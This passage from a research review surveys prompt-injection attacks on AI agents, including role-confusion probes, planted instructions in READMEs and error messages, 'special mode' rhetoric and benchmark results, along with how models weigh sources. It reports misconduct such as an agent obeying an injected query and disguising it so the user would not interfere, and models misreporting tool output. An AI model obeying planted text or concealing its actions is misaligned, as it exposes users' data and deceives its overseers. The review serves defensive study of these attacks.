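One way to decide between the accounts is to change the model's activations without changing the text. Mogford, who tests models by attacking them, found effects on gpt-oss-20b in the same direction as the main results, then tried steering the model on 16 harmful requests. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. It changed CoTness but hardly changed compliance. As a control, Mogford also steered with a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks.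 This barely changed compliance either, so the method was too weak for the first result to support the thermometer account.

Mogford next tried patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Replacing the original passage's activations with those of a reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much. Two other findings suggest that CoTness is a sign of what makes a passage succeed rather than the cause. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions that the probe measures, and among passages in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted success.

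Charles Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature and not the place to intervene. He also conceded that the rewriting experiment changes too many things at once to rule out other explanations. He bases his causal argument more on the agent tests. In those tests, the command stays the same and the researchers measure Userness before the model responds, so compliance cannot cause Userness. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with both the real tags and claims about who is speaking, and also affect compliance. Ye argues that such a factor would be the perceived role or part of it.

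Economists call this an instrumental-variables argument. It works if the wrapper affects compliance only through the perceived role, which may not be the case. A wrapper that imitates a chat format might also raise compliance by making the command stand out from the rest of the page. Holding the claimed role constant doesn't rule this out, because wrappers with the same claimed role can differ in how much they make the command stand out. The argument is still stronger than the one from forged reasoning, where the whole passage changes.

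Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, intervened on other models and got mixed results. They define role by what the user wants done with a text. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction if the user asks the model to carry it out, and data if the user asks for a summary of a note that contains it. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using examples in which quotation marks mostly accompanied one role, then tested them on examples with the pattern reversed. The probes still ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data about 92% of the time (chance is 50%). A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 51%. So these models represent whether a text is meant to be followed as an instruction, at least when nothing in it imitates another role.

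The same distinction was a poor means of controlling behaviour. In a simple choice between two tools, Yu and colleagues patched only the part of Qwen's activations that lies along the role direction. This reversed 82% to 98% of the choices in later layers but none in earlier layers, where a probe could already read the role. The two runs they combined differed in which tool the user wanted, not in anyone's role, so the direction probably carries other information besides role. When they used the direction to defend an agent against simulated attacks, the attacks' success rate stayed near its starting value of 34.6%. A direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks reduced it to 21.2%.

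A model may also perceive a role correctly and disobey anyway. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of its direct conflicts with the user, although its activations contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict. Such claims need care. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that models recognised forged authority and then acted on it, but the revised version withdraws this because the automatic check for recognition had mostly matched negated phrases. The remaining, weaker finding is that the activations contain cues about the source.

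In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found support for Ye and colleagues in two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probes to measure the Systemness of injected text and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs. If role confusion matters, the probe should pick out successful attacks more easily than failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma. Role confusion may be one step towards a successful attack, but measuring how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task picked out successful attacks better, scoring 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

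All the probe results come from open models, because a probe needs access to the model's activations. Ye and colleagues probed four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the agent tests on the smallest. The probes also don't distinguish between sources that share a tag, such as a maintainer and a stranger commenting on the same issue.

The forged-reasoning attack worked on closed models in late 2025. Ye and colleagues write that the leading ones now mostly resist it, apparently by detecting that the forged text doesn't sound like their own reasoning. This defence still depends on style, which an attacker can keep adjusting. Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks also makes models rely less on their genuine reasoning. If so, a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do.

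## When models obey instructions found in files and tool outputs

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give tool output no authority of its own, but models sometimes obey instructions in it anyway. How often they do depends on the model. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in tool output, while an open Qwen model failed to resist about 95% of the time. The rate also depends on what the instruction asks for, how it is presented and how many times an attacker can try.

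### How the tests are scored

Suppose someone adds a line to the invoicing project's README asking the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. The user still wants the failing test fixed, so a tester records both task success (the agent fixed the test) and attack success (it sent the list). An agent that stops work at the first odd sentence would score zero on both. Testers therefore also measure how well the agent does the tasks when no instruction has been planted.

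The tester also needs a definition of obeying. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counts an attack only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes. Over *N* trials, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[target appears in the arguments of an action]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that merely promises to send the email does not add to the total.

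McCauley and colleagues report the opposite figure, compliance, which is the share of tests in which the model keeps to the higher-ranking requirement. Because a model can sometimes pass by refusing to do anything, they had another model judge 10,000 passing answers to tests with planted instructions. It rated 79% of the tasks as fully completed, 17% as substantially completed and 4% as incomplete or not attempted. With ordinary tool output and no planted instruction, the models completed 98.3% of tasks. In most of the passing answers, then, the model resisted the planted instruction and still did the task.

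### From InjecAgent to IH-Benchmark

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 test cases, each with an instruction planted in the first tool result and always in the same style. Rashidi reports that GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases. AgentDojo, released the same year by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures both attack success and how well the agent completes 97 ordinary tasks. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's guard programs together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

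Some newer models have low rates even without such help. In 2026 Kariyappa and Suh measured 3.69% on AgentDojo for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and also found low rates for GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once most of them score close to zero.

IH-Benchmark has 1,824 tests in which tool output conflicts with the user's task. In some, the model is given a ready-made email, calendar entry, file or web page, while in others it works as a coding, retail or health-support agent and chooses its own tool calls. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each. Average compliance with the higher-authority instruction was 69.6%, compared with 84.6% in a separate set of tests where a user contradicted the system message. The two sets contain different tasks, so the source of the instruction may not explain the whole gap.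 A model can do well against users but much worse against tool output, as Grok 4.20 did, with scores of 92.7% and 61.2%.

The averages differ greatly by what the planted instruction tries to change:

| Target of the planted instruction | Average compliance with the user's requirements |
|---|---|
| What information the model discloses | 80.3% |
| Which actions it takes | 77.7% |
| The details of an action it may take | 76.7% |
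| The accuracy or completeness of its report | 66.7% |
| The task itself, or a step in it | 66.6% |
| The language or format of its answer | 49.8% |

Models refused to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but kept to the user's language only 46% of the time when a document told them to switch. They seem to have been judging harm more than ranking sources, since a model that ranked sources would reject both requests for the same reason. McCauley and colleagues concede that developers' safety training may cover some of the actions they tested, which would produce the same pattern.

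Judging instructions by their harm is reasonable, but it fails when the harm is not obvious. When the planted text asked the model to misreport what a tool had returned, average compliance was only 45.4%. The user would get a false answer with no visible sign of an attack. GLM 5, an open model, resisted over 90% of attempts to make it disclose information or take unauthorised actions, but scored 56.8% on keeping its reports accurate and complete.

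The coding agent in these tests finds the planted instruction in a project's README, the retail agent finds it in a product description, and the health-support agent finds it in a ticket. McCauley and colleagues average the three settings together with the ready-made examples, so their main results do not show whether agents follow instructions in a README more often than those in a product description. They also have no separate category for code comments. The experiment with hostile repositories by He and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to the invoicing project, and its results for text left at the tool level varied with the harness.

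### Presentation and warnings

McCauley and colleagues presented the same kinds of instruction in four ways. When they appended the instruction to the tool's output, average compliance with the user was 75.4%. It fell to 69.6% when they added formatting that made the instruction seem to be outside the document, which fits the evidence on role confusion. Acknowledging the document's real content first made no difference on average. Asking the model to pause its task and switch to the new one lowered compliance with the user to 64.0%. Grok 4.20, however, resisted the explicit switch far better than the plain version, perhaps because the switch made the attack easier to recognise.

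System-level warnings about tool output raised compliance on average, from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with a short one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%, so a developer who adds a warning has to test whether it works on their model. The user's wording had a smaller effect. Compliance was about four points higher when the user described the desired result than when the user named the tool to call.

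### Instructions in error messages

An agent has to react to an error, so an instruction inside the error message may look like a step in fixing it. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this idea on four models. Each model worked as a developer's assistant with a code-search tool, which returned an error containing an instruction to email workspace data to an outside address. For comparison, Patel and Pai put the same instruction into three successful search results.

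Only Qwen3-Coder obeyed instructions in tool results that reported success, and it did so in two of three cases, for an average of 16.7% across the four models. The first error message worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 but not on GPT-5.5 or Qwen3-Coder, an average of 50%. Patel and Pai describe this as a tripling, but it rests on one error message per model, and Qwen3-Coder obeyed less often than before. They then varied the error message one feature at a time and kept the most effective versions until they had an attack that worked on every model. They did not refine the success results in the same way, so the final 100% is not a fair comparison with 16.7%.

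All four models obeyed the instruction when it was in the middle of the error message, between the explanation of the error and a harmless continuation, but only two did when it was at the start. Official-looking details and urgency mattered less, except on models that already obeyed most versions.

GPT-5.5 obeyed the smallest share of versions, 23%, and it flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the cases where it obeyed. None of the messages worked in two finished products, Codex and Gemini CLI, and both warned of an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' safeguards and the fact that both had another way to search the code, which left them little to repair after the error.

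### Position and rhetoric

Rashidi tested whether it matters how early an agent encounters an instruction. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and used the ReAct method, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. They received 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls. Rashidi planted an instruction in the result of the first call, then repeated the tasks with the instruction in the results of later calls.

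| Tool call with the planted text | Obeyed | Read but not obeyed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to zero, mostly because the agent finished its work before it reached the text. Of the runs in which it did reach the text, it obeyed the text in 12 of 18 at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second. That difference is far too small to show that the model had become more resistant. Position still matters to an attacker, since a file that every agent opens first, as the README is in many projects, is more useful than one that few agents open.

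Rashidi also varied the rhetoric at the first call. A plain request succeeded in 25% of trials, a message that claimed authority and urgency in 60%, and one that told the model it had entered a special mode in 75%. Rashidi compared each style with the authoritative one using Fisher's exact test and found no significant difference. But the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.004 for the special-mode message (15 successes out of 20) against the plain request (5 out of 20). So rhetoric probably did affect this model, though results from one small model on 20 tasks are weak evidence about others.

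### More than a few ranks

Even a model that always put its user above its tools would need finer distinctions, because a maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment both arrive as tool output, but the maintainer's should count for more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches a numbered privilege tag to each instruction and tells the model to follow the lower number when instructions conflict. If an instruction at privilege 3 asks for two-space indentation and another at privilege 7 asks for four, the model should use two. The tags are genuine and no instruction is disguised, so the tests measure only whether a model can apply a ranking it has been given.

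The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. To pass a task, a model must follow every instruction that takes precedence, and in the coding half its program must also work. Of 13 models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

These scores understate how often models handle individual instructions correctly, because one mistake fails the whole task. The coding tasks have about six winning instructions each. A model that handled each one correctly 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the tasks (0.87⁶). Still, an agent that gets about one project rule in eight wrong would annoy most users.

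To study the effect of scale, Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of coding tasks, with six levels and no conflicts, eight levels and four conflicts, and 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. They kept the number of winning instructions the same. From the easiest set to the hardest, accuracy fell least for a small Qwen model, by 6.8 percentage points, and most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 24.1. Because levels and conflicts rose together, the experiment cannot show which caused the decline.

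The way the ranks are written also affects accuracy, although it shouldn't. Switching to a second format, in which larger numbers mean higher priority, lowered the coding accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by about eight points each. Zhang and colleagues then shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order. In five of six models, this reversed the result on at least 8% of tasks, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models seem to respond partly to the numbers' values, not just their order. GPT-5.4's coding accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting tested.

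### The step at which reasoning fails

Kariyappa and Suh looked for the first mistake in the models' written reasoning, because a wrong answer alone does not show why a model broke the ranking. In an identification failure, the model omits or misstates an instruction that should apply. In a resolution failure, it includes the right instructions but gives priority to the wrong one. In a realisation failure, it gives priority to the right instruction in its reasoning but violates that instruction in its final answer.

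One study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. On rules about format and wording, the models generally failed more often in longer conversations. With no exchanges in between, the Qwen model mostly chose the wrong instruction to follow. As the conversation grew, it increasingly lost track of the system message's instruction altogether. Gemma shifted the same way but failed much less often.

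Safety rules produced different failures. Qwen still tended to choose the wrong instruction to follow, while Claude mostly made the right decision but did not carry it out. In one of the safety tests, the system message forbade the model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, but included it in the pseudocode.

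None of these conflicts involved tool output, so the results apply to files and web pages only by analogy. The analogy is close for the effect of distance, because an agent's tool results also push the user's request further back in the context. The diagnosis also relies on a second model to interpret the first model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh do not treat as a complete record of what the first model computed.

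A simpler experiment by Kariyappa and Suh suggests that models often follow the wrong instruction even when they can detect that it conflicts with a higher-priority one. Gemma had a standing instruction to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. But when asked separately whether the last message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was almost always right.

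They turned this into two self-checks. One runs alongside the main answer and looks for conflicts in the input. The other reviews the draft answer and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Reviewing drafts cut failures on format and wording rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but made the median wait 48% longer. On AgentDojo, either check reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero. Detecting an attack doesn't always stop it, though. When an attacker kept revising the message, the input check had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded.

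### Rates for recent models

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates are low in many settings, but they depend on the setting as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in IH-Benchmark, but its results in other tests varied widely. VentureBeat reports from the model's February 2026 system card that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

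The chance of at least one success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.178, this would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. Reaching that level actually took about 200, so some situations must be easy to exploit and others very hard. An average rate per attempt doesn't show this variation, and an attacker will look for the easy situations.

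Later models resist these attacks better. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses had success rates of 2.09% against coding agents running Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against those running Fable 5, according to Anthropic figures cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

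OpenAI's August 2026 figures separate attacks typed by a user from attacks hidden in tool output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks, which came from a model trained to find them. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on the most resistant version, Luna. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a deployed system will be breached.

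A model that rarely fails against a fixed set of attacks may fail more often against an attacker who sees which attempts don't work and rewrites them. Kariyappa and Suh's better self-check cut GPT-5.3's failures by 86% under fixed attacks but only 45% under adaptive ones.

Obeying an injected instruction can also look like helping the user. Reco, a security company, planted a false routing note in a sales record that Fable 5 was reading as a customer-management agent. The system prompt instructed the model to treat such records as data and to flag any instructions in them. The note contained an instruction to look up another company's deals, which was unrelated to the user's task. Fable 5 ran the query and described it as a check for an existing deal, so that the user would not interfere with it.

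### Ignoring instructions that should count

A model could score perfectly against every one of these attacks by ignoring all instructions in tool output, but it would also ignore the README's test command in the invoicing project. IH-Benchmark would not reveal this problem because its comparison tasks contain ordinary tool content with no planted instructions. They test whether a model can still read a file and answer a question, but not whether it will follow a legitimate instruction inside the file.

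An attack success rate can be low because the model does less. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of Rashidi's planted instructions, partly because it resisted them and partly because it made fewer tool calls. Patel and Pai found that Qwen3-Coder abandoned the user's original search in 88% of its runs, whether or not it obeyed the attacker, so an attack can disrupt the user's task even when it fails.

Defences can also disrupt legitimate work. Patel and Pai recommend watching for action words such as "run" or "delete" in error messages, and asking the user before doing anything an error message suggests. This would have stopped the attack in their experiment, but it would also interrupt the agent over the missing library in the invoicing project, where the suggested command is probably correct. Pausing before an installation is reasonable, but if the agent also paused before every suggested retry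 or corrected file path, users would soon start approving requests without reading them.

Zhang and colleagues' tests penalise a model for neglecting a valid instruction, but their pass rate does not distinguish this error from following an invalid one. A better test would keep the text the same and change only the user's request, as Kariyappa and Suh did with the email about a release date. The agent would find the README's test command once after the user asks it to fix the bug and once after the user asks it to summarise the project. It should run the command in the first case and only mention it in the second.

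## Which named sources models believe

A model that ignores every instruction in a document still has to decide whether to believe the document's claims. When two documents disagree, people often check who published them, but early research on how models choose between conflicting documents left this information out.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected yes-or-no questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave models pairs of paragraphs, one for each answer, and measured how often each paragraph matched the model's answer. Features that people treat as signs of quality, such as scientific references, had little effect on this rate or lowered it slightly. Relevance mattered far more, and adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the rate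 substantially. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The study also left out web addresses and publication dates, so its result concerns a page's wording, not its publisher's name.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Real disagreements are a poor test of whether a source's name affects what a model believes. If the BBC and a blogger disagree about an event, a model may side with the BBC because of its name or because of what the model learned about the event in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ruled out prior knowledge by inventing both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, which produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differ on a single fact. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table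 and 14 August 1987 in the other.

Above each table they put a source, which was a government office (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a local newspaper, a random social media username or an ordinary personal name. The model then had to choose answer A or answer B. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of the sources as a change in the probability of an answer:

SP = P(A | *C′*) − P(A | *C*)

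Here *C* is the prompt without sources, *C′* is the same prompt with them, and SP is the source preference. Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when the prompt attributes that date to the registry and the other to a username. The preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes any bias towards the date itself. Many models also favour tables in a certain position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. "Preference" in this research means only a measurable tendency of this kind.

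The researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked as having no source. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users tied for last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt.

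The models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference between newspapers disappeared when Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figures as article IDs, so the models were not simply responding to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

These prompts didn't contain enough information to determine when Sarah Kim was born, so the best reply would often have been that the question had no answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with that reply as an option. Most models still picked one of the two values most of the time, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking of sources as before.

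### Repetition against credibility

The ranking no longer held when a weak source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government office against a rival claim from social media, presented in three ways. The last column gives the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with one table from one user.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Users | Copies | Change |
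|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| One table that names both users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

When the social media claim appeared twice, all the models favored it over the government office's claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once but was attributed to two users, they still favored the government office's claim.

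A careful reader would do the reverse. Suppose the office is right 90% of the time and each user 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both dates seem equally likely at first. If the office and one user disagree, the probability that the office is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.79. A second user who independently reached the same answer does add evidence, which should lower the probability to about 0.62. The models moved by about 30 points for the copy and only about 6 for the extra user.

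People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, when a statement seems more accurate to them because they have seen it before. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but it usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better, though they tried it on only one small model.

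Repetition is common in retrieved text, since a search can return several pages that copied the same press release. In the invoicing project, two people might quote the maintainer's comment that the test is out of date. The agent would then read the claim three times, but the maintainer would still be its only source. But the models in the experiment chose a letter without writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might notice that two tables have the same source.

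### Real outlets, journals and shops

Invented names show how models treat a type of source, but a real name also carries a reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested real names on 12 models from six developers. The models compared pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, and chose which had the higher journalistic standards. Similar tests used research papers from different journals and products from different online shops. Because the content was equivalent and the order balanced, a consistent choice had to come from the name. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

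The models' preferences depended on the topic, as they should. The models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics but only 19% of the time on computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other choices are harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics.

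Khan and colleagues also asked the models to compare the sources directly, with no stories or papers attached. The match between these stated preferences and the models' actual choices varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues made the same comparison in 195 cases. Asking directly strengthened the model's preference in 139 of them and reversed a clear preference in 38. A developer who wants to know which sources a model relies on therefore has to observe its choices, preferably on tasks close to its real work.

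One source can also appear under several names, such as a brand, a web address and a social media handle. Many models treated these the same way as long as the names looked similar. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one. In the invoicing project, a stranger might comment from an account whose name differs from the maintainer's by one letter.

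### Choosing from live search results

In those experiments the researchers chose what the models read. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The models worked on 4,822 requests. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address, and the model chose which ones to show the user.

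Real items differ in quality, so Song and colleagues compared only items from the same results list that met the same requirements. Another model judged this from the titles and excerpts, without seeing the sources, and agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers also reran every list in rotated order until each item had appeared in every position. From these matched comparisons they estimated a rating β for each source, with the average source at zero, and turned it into a preference score:

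τ = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1 + ν*e*^(β/2))

The term with ν allows for ties, in which the agent selected both items or neither. A score of 0.10 means an agent is expected to select the source's items 10 percentage points more often than an average source's. The table shows how the scores of some common websites varied across the 12 models.

| Website | Search | Lowest and highest score (percentage points) |
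|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Target | Products | 0 to +12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 to −19 |
| ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research | Papers | +16 to +47 |
| Medium, a blogging site | Papers | −26 to −5 |

Some of these differences are easy to justify. For example, a Facebook post may mention a suitable hotel but still be a poor place to book it, and the matching does not capture this. The gap between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to explain because they offer much the same service.

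Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted only cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent selected the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred source and the better one came from a source the model tended to avoid. The rate was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when the model had no clear preference about either source. These figures are medians across the models and types of search.

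The contrast between 68% and 2% does not isolate the effect of a source's name. The researchers had used the same search runs to classify sources as preferred or avoided, and a preferred site might also write clearer descriptions, which would help its items in both analyses. To test the name's effect, they hid every web address and source name in the results and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. Most of that change came from the web address.

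They also took matched pairs of items and swapped their web addresses without changing the text. In shopping, models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when it had the preferred shop's address. Llama-4-Maverick had the largest difference, choosing the same products 82% of the time under preferred addresses and 18% under the others. The effect was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, though for three of the models the hotel effect could have been due to chance. The agent had to choose exactly one of two similar items, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. The effect on a full page of results is probably smaller.

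### Credentials and orders to defer

A prompt can also describe a source's qualifications or tell the model whose judgment should prevail. Barkett (2026) tested both in a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, then saw the other's rating and could revise their own. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

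In a pilot study, the prompts described the partners' credentials and expertise. The two copies' deference rates differed by only 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .23). For the full experiment, Barkett made one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. The junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a difference of 35 points. With equal roles, the copies deferred in 44% and 42% of trials, so the unequal roles lowered the senior's rate by about as much as they raised the junior's.

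Barkett suggests that the models treat a doctorate as information about a partner, but treat a statement of precedence as an instruction. This matches the distinction between reliability and authority. The two partners were copies of one model, so neither was likely to be more accurate, but the system prompt gave one of them the authority to settle the rating. Barkett's pilot tested one old, small model on one task, so the small effect it found can't show that credentials never matter. But academic titles also had a weak effect on the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

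Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and concluded that differences in capability outweigh status, but the evidence for this is less convincing. When the two had equal roles, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one in 76% of trials, far more often than it deferred to its own copy. This difference may be because two copies of a model often give the same rating, so neither has a different rating to defer to.

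Barkett assigned the roles in the system prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a model would also defer to a web page that claimed the same precedence for its author.

### When a preference is reasonable

A source's name is useful evidence about whatever the text leaves out. Song and colleagues found that sources whose items met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.68 for papers and 0.60 for hotels. A shopper with long experience of the same sites might well have similar preferences. But a site's average adds little information when an item's merits are already visible, and a model that still relies on the average gives the site's reputation too much weight relative to the evidence about the item itself.

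Song and colleagues tested this with prices. When a request set a price limit and a product's text gave no price, some agents justified choosing a preferred shop's product by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. The researchers then gave both products the same price, within the limit. The preferred shop's share of the choices fell in all five models they tested. In Tulu-3-8B, a small open model, it fell from 88% to 59%, but in Qwen3.5-27B it fell only from 96% to 94%. Tulu's drop is roughly what one would expect if it had used the shop's name to guess the price. Qwen's remaining preference might reflect assumptions about other things the text left out, such as delivery and returns, or a bias towards the name itself.

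The same uncertainty affects the 68% figure, because the judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt showed it. An agent that chose the "worse" item may have guessed, perhaps correctly, that a good shop's product had a required feature that wasn't shown. The guess is still unfair to the other shop, whose product was shown to have it.

News is a harder case because people disagree about which outlets are reliable. Khan and colleagues took coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side, and asked models to choose one of the three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and articles written from a right-leaning perspective were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.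 This suggests the models were choosing at least partly by the outlet's name rather than the article's content.

Schuster and colleagues consider a general trust in institutions good on the whole, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They conclude that no single ranking of sources would be right in every context.

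Users who want a different balance can't get it just by telling a model to disregard the source. In the AllSides test, an instruction not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes increased the skew. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, which changed the preferred shop's share by at most 1.3 points. Giving the model something else to rely on worked better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling models that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, which may be false. Developers can also weaken the preference by removing the names before the model chooses, but this would hide a medical journal's name from a model looking for medical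 research.

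## Whether models use a source's track record and the quality of its evidence

A publisher's name is only a rough guide to how often its claims are true. Schuster and colleagues found that models rank institutions above individuals. A prompt can also state a source's past record, or include enough of the evidence for the model to check it. Researchers can then use probability theory to calculate how much weight each report deserves, and compare the model's choices with that standard.

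### How much weight a report deserves

Suppose two contributors to the invoicing project disagree about the bank. One writes that it counts every month as 30 days (A), and the other that it uses calendar months (B). The first contributor's earlier claims were right 7 times in 8, and the second's 4 times in 8. Assume that A and B seem equally likely at first and that the two people make their mistakes independently. If A is true, the first contributor is right and the second is wrong, so Bayes' rule gives

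P(A) = (7/8 × 4/8) / (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 0.875

The second contributor is right only half the time, so that report doesn't change the probability of either answer. If the two people swap records, P(A) becomes 0.125. An agent that picks the likelier answer should therefore change its choice whenever they swap.

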